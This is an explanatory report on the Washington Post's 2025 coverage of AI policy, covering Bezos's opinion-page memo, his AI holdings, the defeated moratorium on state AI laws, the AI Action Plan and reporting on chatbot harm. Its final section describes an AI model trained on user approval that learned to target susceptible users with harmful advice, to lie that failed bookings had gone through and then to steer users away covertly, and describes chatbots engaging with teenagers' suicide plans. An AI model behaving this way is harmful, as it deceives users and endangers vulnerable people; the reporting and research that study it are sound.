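# The Washington Post's coverage of AI policy and AI risk in 2025

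## The Post, its owner and the new rule for its opinion pages

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper in Washington, D.C. It was founded in 1877 and became known for its reporting on national politics. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned it since 2013. In 2025 its reporters covered the Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws, and harm linked to AI chatbots. Its opinion section also argued about AI policy, but under a rule that Bezos set that February.

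Much of the political debate was about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The moratorium was a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, at first for ten years. AI risk means harm caused by AI, ranging from injury to individual users to catastrophe or loss of human control.

### Newsroom and opinion section

The Post's newsroom and opinion section are separate, and each has its own editor. In 2025, executive editor Matt Murray ran the newsroom, which is made up of reporters and news editors. Will Lewis, the publisher and chief executive, oversaw both sections and answered to Bezos, who had hired him. In the ethics policy on its website in 2020, the Post called the separation between news columns and editorial pages "solemn and complete". Reporters could still interpret events in articles labeled "Analysis", while "Opinion" marked columns and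 blogs from the opinion section.

The Washington Post's opinion section publishes unsigned editorials, which give the newspaper's own opinion, and signed columns, which give only the writer's. In 2020 the Post described its editorials as the view of the institution, which the members of an editorial board reach through debate. Some columnists are on the staff, while guest columns come from outside writers. Washington City Paper explained that owners can use the editorial page for their own views, though more often the page's writers have worked out positions among themselves. An instruction from Bezos to the opinion section therefore changes the Post's official positions and can change which outside writers it publishes, but it should not affect news coverage.

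### Bezos as owner before 2025

Bezos bought the paper from the Graham family. He paid $250 million, according to the Associated Press report *Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos says opinion pages will defend free market* (Kellman, 2025). He promised at the time that the paper's duty would remain to its readers "and not to the private interests of its owners", a promise close in wording to the principles that an earlier owner, Eugene Meyer, wrote for the Post in 1935.

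Bezos seems to have kept that promise for about a decade. In 2022 Dan Froomkin, a former Post columnist and a critic of the paper, wrote about his ownership for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Several reporters told Froomkin there was no evidence that Bezos had ever weighed in on anything but business strategy, though one admitted to "a little bit of reluctance to take him on". Froomkin also quoted the media scholar Rodney Benson, who noted that the Post's ethics policy had a long section on journalists' conflicts of interest but nothing on how the paper should cover its owner's. A spokeswoman replied that the paper "discloses its ownership within articles when applicable". Some Post editorials in late 2025 did not tell readers that the paper or its owner had a financial interest in the subject.

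Bezos intervened openly in October 2024, when he stopped the editorial board's planned endorsement of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, eleven days before the election. Lewis presented the decision as a return to the paper's roots. But Steven Mufson, who worked at the Post for thirty-five years, found in CJR's *The Real Story of the Washington Post's Editorial Independence* (2025) that the paper had endorsed a candidate in every presidential race since Jimmy Carter ran, except that of 1988. Bezos defended the decision by arguing that endorsements sway no voters and create "a perception of bias". Editorial writers resigned, and more than 300,000 people canceled their digital subscriptions within days, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Jeff Bezos' revamp of 'Washington Post' opinions leads editor to quit*.

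### The memo of 26 February 2025

Four months later, Bezos announced in a note to the staff that the opinion pages would run pieces every day "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets". They would cover other topics as well, "but viewpoints opposing those pillars will be left to be published by others". He also posted the note on X, and TheWrap's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Quits as Jeff Bezos Sets New Focus* printed it in full.

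The main change was in that last sentence. Many newspapers have an editorial line, but American papers have for years also printed contributors who disagree with it. Bezos thought this practice was out of date. He wrote that a newspaper with a local monopoly might once have seen offering a broad range of views as a service to its readers, but "today, the internet does that job". He also wrote that freedom had made America successful because it minimizes coercion and drives invention, and that the market for news and opinion underserved views that support freedom.

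Bezos defined neither pillar and did not mention AI, so whoever edited the section had considerable discretion in applying the pillars to it. An editor could treat a state law requiring AI companies to test their models as a restraint on free markets, and a law against AI surveillance as a defense of personal liberties. Preemption is harder to classify because it uses federal power to remove state rules.

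David Shipley, the opinion editor since 2022, resigned. Bezos had offered to let him lead the new section, but only if his answer was "hell yes". Michigan Public reported that Shipley told his writers he had wanted a "broader, pluralistic place". He had pointed out to Bezos that the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages had followed a similar policy for decades, and warned that the change would break the Post's promise to hold power to account.

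Senior news editors raised concerns the same day. Murray told them that Bezos had given no indication of wanting to interfere with news coverage, and then wrote to the whole newsroom that its independent work "remains unchanged". Because Bezos employed Murray, the reporting that followed is better evidence of the newsroom's independence than his assurance.

In response, more than 75,000 digital subscribers canceled within 48 hours. In March the columnist Ruth Marcus left after four decades at the paper. She wrote in her resignation letter, which NPR obtained and Michigan Public (2025) quoted, that the new rule threatened readers' trust that columnists write what they believe, "not what the owner has deemed acceptable".

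### From Shipley to O'Neal

Mary Duenwald, the deputy opinion editor, ran the section in the interim. In June the Post named Adam O'Neal, then a Washington correspondent for The Economist, as Shipley's successor. O'Neal introduced himself in a video, which Reilly covered for CNN in *The Washington Post has a new Opinion editor four months after Bezos*. O'Neal said the section would be "stalwart advocates of free markets and personal liberties" and "unapologetically patriotic", with a basic optimism about the country's future. He said it would not lecture readers or demand that they think in certain ways about policy.

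O'Neal started on Monday 14 July 2025, according to *WaPo's Looming Opinion Overhaul* (Darcy, 2025). The date matters when linking the memo to particular articles on AI. Congress dropped the moratorium before O'Neal arrived, so the opinion pages covered that first fight under Duenwald. O'Neal had been in charge for nine days when the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July.

By then the Post had also offered buyouts to staff, including its opinion writers. On the day the AI Action Plan was released, Poynter (2025), the website of a journalism institute, described a "mass exodus" of columnists. In its view, the company had designed the buyouts to reduce their number. A shift in the section's opinions after July could therefore come from the pillars, O'Neal's own judgment or the change in writers.

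### An owner's choice or an accommodation with Trump

The legal scholar Jonathan Turley defended the memo at length in *Bravo, Mr. Bezos*. He argued that a newspaper's owner is entitled to set its position, and that the staff had not objected when earlier owners shared their priorities. The announcement concerned the paper's editorial position and did not intrude on reporting. Turley also thought that the Post had driven away moderates and conservatives, and that nobody could expect Bezos to lose millions on a paper for one half of the country. Mufson, no admirer of Bezos's recent conduct, agreed in CJR that the owner "clearly has the right to dictate content". Readers can at least see where a paper stands when it declares a line, as the Wall Street Journal does by printing "free markets, free people" over its editorials.

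Turley's argument is weaker on outside contributors. He read the memo as leaving room for diverse opinions on the op-ed pages, where signed columns appear, and said he would oppose a purge of liberal views. His reading is hard to reconcile with Bezos's plain statement that other publishers could publish opposing views.

Critics thought Bezos was making peace with Trump. In a statement that Kellman quoted, Marty Baron, the Post's executive editor until 2021, said he had no doubt that Bezos was acting "out of fear of the consequences for his other business interests". The circumstances fit that explanation. Bezos's companies have billions of dollars in dealings with the federal government. He gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and sat behind Trump at the swearing-in, and Amazon paid $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump.

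Andrew Rosenthal, a former editorial page editor of the New York Times, argued in CJR's *From Marty Baron to Robber Baron* (2025) that Bezos was inconsistent to stop an endorsement in October 2024 so that the Post would not look biased, and then order an entirely one-sided opinion section in February. Rosenthal also found the pillars too vague to guide anyone, and asked whether "personal liberties" included voting rights or a woman's medical decisions. His charge of inconsistency is stronger than Baron's charge because it doesn't require guessing Bezos's motive. Bezos could give the perhaps incomplete answer that a paper can decline to back candidates and still defend principles.

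The evidence about the motive is circumstantial. Bezos stood by the Post's reporting throughout Trump's first term, when Trump tried more than once to hurt his businesses. The commentator Matthew Yglesias suggested in Slow Boring's *Trump threatens personal liberty and free markets* that Bezos may also have resented President Biden for promoting Lina Khan to run the Federal Trade Commission. Khan is a legal scholar who made her name by arguing for antitrust action against Amazon.

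Yglesias preferred to take Bezos at his word and work out what his principles would require. A paper that believed in free markets would have to attack Trump's tariffs, and especially the exemptions from them, which encourage companies to court the president. Apple asked for 15 exemptions in Trump's first term and got 10. A paper that believed in personal liberties would have to object when the administration put pressure on the press. Yglesias added the rule of law as a third principle, because the other two cannot last without it. Columns that praised companies for striking political bargains with the White House would be a sign that the change was craven. This test relies on the published articles rather than on Bezos's intentions. For AI, it means checking whether editorials that opposed state regulation of the industry criticized federal meddling in it just as strongly.

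### Financial ties that bear on AI

Bezos's "other business interests", as Baron called them, include a large stake in AI, most of it through Amazon. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Bezos, the company's executive chair, as the holder of 950 million shares on 24 February 2026, or 8.8% of the total. He can vote about 68 million of those shares but has no investment power over them. The rest were worth some $204 billion at the closing price of 31 December 2025.

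Laws on AI developers, or on data centers and their electricity, directly affect Amazon, the main source of Bezos's wealth. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out computing power from its data centers, and AI developers are among its biggest customers. One cluster, Project Rainier, has more than 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. Amazon said with its 2025 results that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, trains its models there. AWS signed a new agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the same period. By mid-2026, Amazon reported, AWS's AI business was earning revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year. Amazon planned to invest $200 billion during 2026 in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, according to Publishers Weekly.

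Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. According to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report, Amazon put $5.3 billion into convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, then $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth. It valued the notes at $13.8 billion at the end of 2024, around the time of the memo, which was already far more than it had paid for them. A year later it valued its notes at $45.8 billion and its nonvoting preferred stock at $14.8 billion, about $60.6 billion in total. Bezos's 8.8% of that is roughly $5.3 billion, a small part of what he owns in Amazon.

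Bezos's own AI company became public knowledge only on 17 November 2025, when Fortune (2025) relayed a New York Times report that he was co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, and that it had $6.2 billion in funding. Readers of the Post's earlier AI editorials could not have known about it. Prometheus builds AI tools for engineers who design physical products such as jet engines. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reports that Bezos was the largest backer of the first funding round but gives no figure for his contribution. A second round in June 2026 raised $12 billion. The company has no corporate ties to Amazon, but a labor federation's investment fund cited it in a proposal that Amazon appoint an independent chair, arguing that Prometheus could become a competitor or a business partner. Amazon's board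 opposed the proposal.

In 2025 Amazon also paid the Post's publishing companies about $840,000 for advertising, $1.9 million related to digital content and $800,000 for data licensing, on what it called arm's-length terms. These sums are tiny compared with the value of the owner's stake in Amazon.

The other is with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) and the Post announced on 22 April 2025 that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from Post articles in answer to relevant questions. Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* noted that the two companies did not disclose the price. Digiday observed that the announcement lacked the provisions for training OpenAI's models that Axel Springer and Time had accepted in earlier deals. Of all these ties, this one is the closest to the newsroom, because ChatGPT displays the reporters' own work and some of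 those reporters were covering OpenAI.

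## Trump's first AI measures and the defeat of the moratorium, January to July 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, according to *Trump’s new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas*, an Associated Press article carried by WCCB Charlotte. Biden had required developers to notify the government when they built a model that could threaten national security. The next day, at the White House, Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank would invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, Boak and Miller reported. GZERO Media listed an Abu Dhabi investment firm as a further backer, and Microsoft, Arm and Nvidia as technology partners. Amazon was in neither group. The Post became a partner of OpenAI three months later.

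On 23 January Trump signed another order, which gave the advisers 180 days to write a new AI policy, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Congress had passed few AI laws, so the rules that still bound AI companies were mostly state laws. Republicans in the House of Representatives turned their attention to those state laws in May.

### The House's ten-year ban

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to the budget bill and approved it by 29 votes to 24 on 14 May, after Democrats tried to remove it. The full House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the ban was in a section on modernizing federal computer systems.

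That section gave the Commerce Department $500 million for the modernization. The House text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), also barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years after enactment. The ban applied to existing laws as well as new ones, and it covered "automated decision systems", which would seem to include ordinary credit scores. The bill defined these systems as any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

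The exceptions were narrow. A law could survive if it met three conditions together:

- Its main purpose and effect had to be to help the adoption of AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
- It could not impose requirements on AI's design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a general law treated comparable systems without AI in the same way.
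- Any fee had to be reasonable and reflect costs.

States could also keep enforcing any provision that carried a criminal penalty. If a state required health insurers to have a person review each claim that an AI model had rejected, the law would fail the first condition because its purpose is to restrict a use of AI. The state could not enforce it until 2035 unless it had made violations a crime.

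State officials of both parties objected almost immediately. The attorneys general of 40 states, including Tennessee's Republican attorney general, signed a letter to Congress, according to the Washington State Attorney General. They called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", as quoted in Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, told reporters that Congress was offering no real solutions and wanted "to tie our hands", according to Fortune (2025).

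### The Post's guest column against the ban

In May, the Post published a guest opinion column, *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, by Scott Brennen and Zeve Sanderson, researchers who produce an annual report on state technology policy. They argued that the moratorium would end the only meaningful effort to protect Americans from AI. They had counted 107 AI-related laws that 41 states enacted in 2024. Colorado had passed broad rules against discrimination by high-risk models, Tennessee had regulated AI replicas of artists, and Wisconsin had required labels on political advertisements made with AI. Other states were considering bills on the use of AI to deny insurance claims, refuse mortgages or inflate rents.

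Brennen and Sanderson conceded that many state proposals were "misguided" and that some would probably hurt American innovation and competition. They acknowledged that state legislators have fewer resources than Congress, that citizens end up with different rights in different places, and that companies find one uniform law easier to obey. They also gave examples of state rules that had backfired, such as environmental regulation that worsened the housing shortage and age-verification laws that helped foreign pornography sites that ignored them.

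They argued from these failures that the country learns by letting states try different rules, because nobody can predict what a rule for a new technology will do. Their example was the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated images. Dozens of states had debated and enacted similar laws over the previous five years. That history supports their claim that state experiments can inform federal law. But neither it nor the figure of 107 laws, which measures legislative activity, is evidence of whether the state laws reduced the harm.

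The column appeared about three months after the February memo, while Duenwald still ran the section. Bezos's rule therefore did not keep a defense of AI regulation out of the paper that spring, even though Bezos's own company had a financial interest in the question. But one column is weak evidence, and an editor could have reconciled it with the two pillars fairly easily. Brennen and Sanderson accepted that overregulation does damage, and they objected to the federal government overriding the states.

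They also covered only harms that people were already suffering or might soon suffer, such as discrimination, denied insurance and fake images. They cited how fast companies were building more powerful systems as a reason to worry about gaps in regulation, but did not discuss catastrophe or loss of human control.

The Post also covered the states' resistance. On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote to Congress in "strong opposition" to the moratorium, PolitiFact reported. One of the organizers' spokesmen was Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican who chairs a state committee on AI regulation and whom Trump had praised weeks earlier for supporting the Take It Down Act. The campaign's announcement, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, quoted Guffey's interview with the Post that day. He told the paper that "the last thing I want to do is stifle innovation",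 but asked whether it was constitutional to remove states' rights to protect their citizens.

### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of the moratorium saw the growing body of state law as a burden on American companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected "thousands of costly, confusing, contradictory technocratic mandates". In Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, Thierer said that a country trying to beat China in AI should avoid "shooting our own innovators in the foot". The National Association of Manufacturers feared a "fifty-state patchwork", in a statement that the measure's Senate sponsors circulated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI Provision*. The National Retail Federation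 granted that there was "much to learn" from states already regulating AI, but wanted a pause on both existing and future laws.

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

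The argument about conflicting rules is stronger for some state laws than for others. Wisconsin's labeling rule for political advertisements and Tennessee's protections for artists make different demands, and a company can obey both. Colorado's law on discrimination supports the argument better. A firm that sells one model nationwide for screening job applicants might have to meet Colorado's standard there and another elsewhere, or build everything to the strictest standard. The argument about China follows only if such costs are large enough to slow American developers, and in mid-2025 the moratorium's supporters were mostly describing costs they expected in the future.

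Opponents replied that Congress was removing protection without replacing it. This was the main objection of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025). Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, thought Congress incapable of meaningful AI regulation but "quite capable of failing to act while also banning states from acting", Fortune reported. The head of the National Conference of State Legislatures also objected on principle, saying the measure infringed the states' authority to legislate, according to Route Fifty.

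Some opponents of the moratorium wanted a single national law as much as its supporters did. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Nashville Scene, "We need a national standard," but rejected a ten-year halt to state enforcement. For her, the question was whether Congress had to pass the federal law before halting enforcement. A moratorium could in theory have pushed Congress to write that law, but it would also have removed the industry's best reason to ask for one, because the state laws that companies complained about would already have been unenforceable.

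Public opinion seemed to favor the moratorium's opponents. In a May poll of 1,022 voters, 59% opposed a ten-year moratorium and 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to PolitiFact. The 59% figure deserves some caution because Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, ran the poll with the research firm Echelon Insights.

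### The Senate's condition on broadband money

The House's plain ban on enforcing state AI laws faced a procedural obstacle in the Senate because it cost the Treasury nothing. Republicans were moving the budget bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill cannot include provisions that leave the budget unchanged or affect it only incidentally, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, explained.

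Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, responded with a committee text on 5 June that would require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal funds. Early accounts differed on which funds. MLex's *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025) named the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. But Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described a condition on a new $500 million allocation for AI infrastructure.

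The new $500 million belonged to the same broadband program as the existing $42.45 billion, which explains the confusion. The existing funding was about 85 times as large. A state that valued its AI laws could turn down a share of the new money with little loss, but refusing its share of the existing funding would mean giving up internet projects it had been planning for years.

The larger sum was at stake only if the government could take grants back. It had already committed the $42.45 billion to the states, but Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) found that the Commerce Department would be able to "deobligate" the money, or cancel the commitment. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Axios (2025) that the administration could then rescind a state's grant and restart it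 only if the state agreed to the pause.

By then the Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises on whether provisions comply with the chamber's rules, had approved a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Cruz revised the text again on 25 June, saying that the pause was voluntary and did not target existing BEAD broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe it. The Center for American Progress thought that the revision tied BEAD money to the pause more closely than before. The two senators were still arguing on 30 June, after voting on the bill had begun, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). If the critics read the power to cancel grants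 correctly, the pause would stop being voluntary once the Commerce Department used that power.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the ELVIS Act

Blackburn wanted to preserve the ELVIS Act of 2024, which made Tennessee the first state to protect people's voices, images and likenesses from imitation by "an algorithm, software, tool or other technology", as quoted by the Nashville Scene. Musicians in Nashville can use it against someone who clones their singing without permission. Cantwell, who was working with Blackburn on similar federal protection, cited the act at a press conference on 18 June as one of hundreds of state laws in danger, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript.

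Blackburn first sent Cruz a private proposal that would have exempted all existing state AI laws, as Axios (2025) reported on 26 June. The compromise the two senators announced a few days later exempted fewer laws. It cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and rights in a person's name, likeness, voice or image. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute welcomed the shorter term and clearer exemptions. News From The States took the new text to mean that Tennessee could keep enforcing the ELVIS Act.

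But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) pointed out that a law on one of the listed subjects was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI or "algorithmic decision systems".

The ELVIS Act easily meets the first requirement because it is about voices and likenesses, but the second is much harder. To comply in Tennessee, a company whose software clones singers' voices would have to get permission from each singer or block users from imitating singers who had refused. Those steps cost money and rule out some of the product's most attractive uses. The company could argue that this burden is disproportionate because it falls heavily on voice-cloning software and hardly at all on other recording tools. Tennessee could answer that the burden is no larger than the protection requires. Both arguments are reasonable, and the words "undue" and "disproportionate"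 do not settle which should win.

The legal research group LawAI concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt, and expected a lot of litigation over the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the test a loophole that left even Tennessee's ELVIS Act exposed, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The critics' reading was better, because the test limited the whole list of exemptions. No court ever ruled on the test, so Tennessee might have won, but it would have had to defend its law with its broadband money at risk, which is a strong reason not to enforce it.

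### Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99–1 vote

Cantwell attacked the deal as a "giveaway to tech companies" in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. Late on Monday 30 June, about a day after the agreement, Blackburn abandoned it. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She said that before blocking state laws, Congress would have to pass a privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children from harmful online content. In a Senate floor speech quoted by IAPP, she said the Senate had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", and that the states had legislated on it.

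Blackburn then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium. Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

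The margin overstates Republican senators' opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, its chief sponsor, voted to delete it once the deal had collapsed. He told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he blamed "outside interests" for its failure, IAPP reported. The vote removed the moratorium from this bill but did not commit 99 senators to leaving AI law to the states.

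### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three weeks after the vote. Kratsios and Sacks, the two advisers who had backed the moratorium, wrote it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the plan as a call to cut regulation and speed up the use of AI, which took the administration further from Biden's focus on safety. The Associated Press saw in it the influence of the technology investors who had supported Trump's campaign. A podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors and entrepreneurs helped stage the launch.

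Although the plan reduced government involvement in some areas, it called for federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truthful" and "ideologically neutral", according to the law firm Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* (2025). This made the plan a good test of Bezos's two pillars for the Post's opinion pages. A writer who believed in free markets could welcome faster permits for data centers, but would also have reason to worry about officials judging the politics of a company's product.

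On state laws, the plan returned to the method the Senate had just rejected. According to Fenwick, the government could withhold federal funding from states with restrictive AI rules to discourage a patchwork of state laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) limited this to AI-related funding and said the government should not interfere with prudent state laws that were not unduly restrictive. This time, the agencies awarding the money would have to decide what "unduly" meant. They could try this without a vote in Congress, but could apply the condition only where existing law gave them discretion over grants. Trump's December order again targeted broadband funds in particular, Fortune (2026) reported.

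## Reporting on chatbot harm and AI companies' safety, May to December 2025

Around 1 June 2025, while the Senate was preparing its own version of the moratorium, The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) described what can go wrong when companies train chatbots to please their users. It began with an AI therapist that researchers had built as an experiment. When Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, wondered about taking methamphetamine to stay alert at work, the therapist replied that "you need a small hit of meth to get through this week". The Post used the study to question changes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all just announced, which collected more data about users or made their chatbots seem friendlier.

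### The study of chatbots trained on approval

AI companies usually pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, cost nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a large language model (LLM) on user ratings instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers.

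One language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and others played the users and rated the replies, with no real users involved. After each round of conversations, an algorithm adjusted the model being trained to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The adjusted model then talked to the next batch of simulated users.

In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. It gave these answers because they earned better ratings, not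 because anyone had instructed it to.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hearing a hard truth, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would rate harmful advice highly. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice and treat everyone else properly.

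If 20 out of 1,000 users reward encouragement to take drugs and the other 980 reward a warning, a model that encourages everyone pleases 20 people and one that warns everyone pleases 980. Only a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training on approval favors it. The researchers got the same result when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

They also tried to prevent the harm. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the bad advice, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about errors but began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the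 original on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

The Post explained the targeting clearly. Micah Carroll, one of the study's lead authors, told the newspaper that "the vast majority of users would only see reasonable answers". But the story left out the failed safeguards, which bear on whether companies could easily fix the problem. It also did not mention that an AI model had supplied the ratings. The study shows what training can do if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues argued that a small fraction is enough. They found similar effects in somewhat larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

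### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The story's best evidence that this mattered outside the laboratory was a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had recently withdrawn. OpenAI had meant to make the chatbot more agreeable, but admitted that the result was "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". According to the Washington Post, the update included versions of the study's methods, because it personalized ChatGPT's replies and steered them toward what would win a thumbs-up. Carroll had not expected major companies to adopt the practice so soon.

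The update shows that a leading company trained a popular product partly on users' approval and had to reverse the change. It is not evidence that ChatGPT singled out susceptible users, the behavior behind the study's most disturbing result. Carroll thought only the companies could detect such targeting, because chats are private, unlike views and likes on social media.

The Post also cited a study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a blog post in which the company called emotional engagement with ChatGPT rare. The Post disclosed in brackets in the story that it had a content partnership with OpenAI.

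### Test accounts, a family's transcripts and shared chats

In August the Post reported on Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, in *Instagram's chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide*. Post reporters and Common Sense Media, the children's group that had campaigned against the moratorium, tested the chatbot, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta’s AI Chatbot*. One bot planned a joint suicide and brought it up again in later conversations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Will Allow Parents To Block AI Chatbots For Teens*. Such tests show that a chatbot can give these replies to an account registered to a teenager, but not how often real teenagers receive them. Meta later announced that parents would be able to block one-on-one chats with its AI characters, but teenagers would keep full access to its general assistant, Meta AI.

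A month later, The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) was about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who killed herself in November 2023. She had talked for less than three months to Hero, a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. Her parents sued the company in September 2025, and the Post's reporters read 300 pages of her conversations.

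The Post used those pages to report details that complicate the parents' case as well as ones that support it. Hero suggested that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to keep a therapy appointment. But when she wrote that she was about to write a suicide note, it answered in the same cheerful tone and promised that they would work through it together. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," her mother told the Post. Her parents alleged that the app never pointed her to a source of help. Character.AI confirmed that it first added a message directing users to a suicide hotline around October 2024, about two years after its launch.

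Character.AI announced that message one day after Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's product liability and wrongful death claims proceed, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The judge was not ready to accept Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected it.

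For a November story, the Post downloaded 93,268 ChatGPT chats that users had shared through public links and the Internet Archive had preserved. It kept about 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. Reviewers sorted a random sample of 500 by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, according to the method note that the website aritang reproduces.

ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" ten times as often as with "no". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* treated this as evidence of flattery and put the number of affirming replies at about 17,500. Some of those replies must have been correct answers to plain questions, so the ratio alone cannot measure flattery. The margin of error also applies only to the collection of shared chats. People probably share conversations they find useful or funny and are less likely to publish one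 about wanting to die.

Only OpenAI could examine ordinary use. In September it had published a study based on the chat logs of 1.5 million users. The Post covered the study in a story that The Nightly ran in Australia as *ChatGPT's most searched*. That story disclosed the Post's agreement with OpenAI, as did the November analysis in the passages that Currier (2025) quoted on a blog. The September story on Juliana also disclosed the agreement, although it mentioned OpenAI only briefly.

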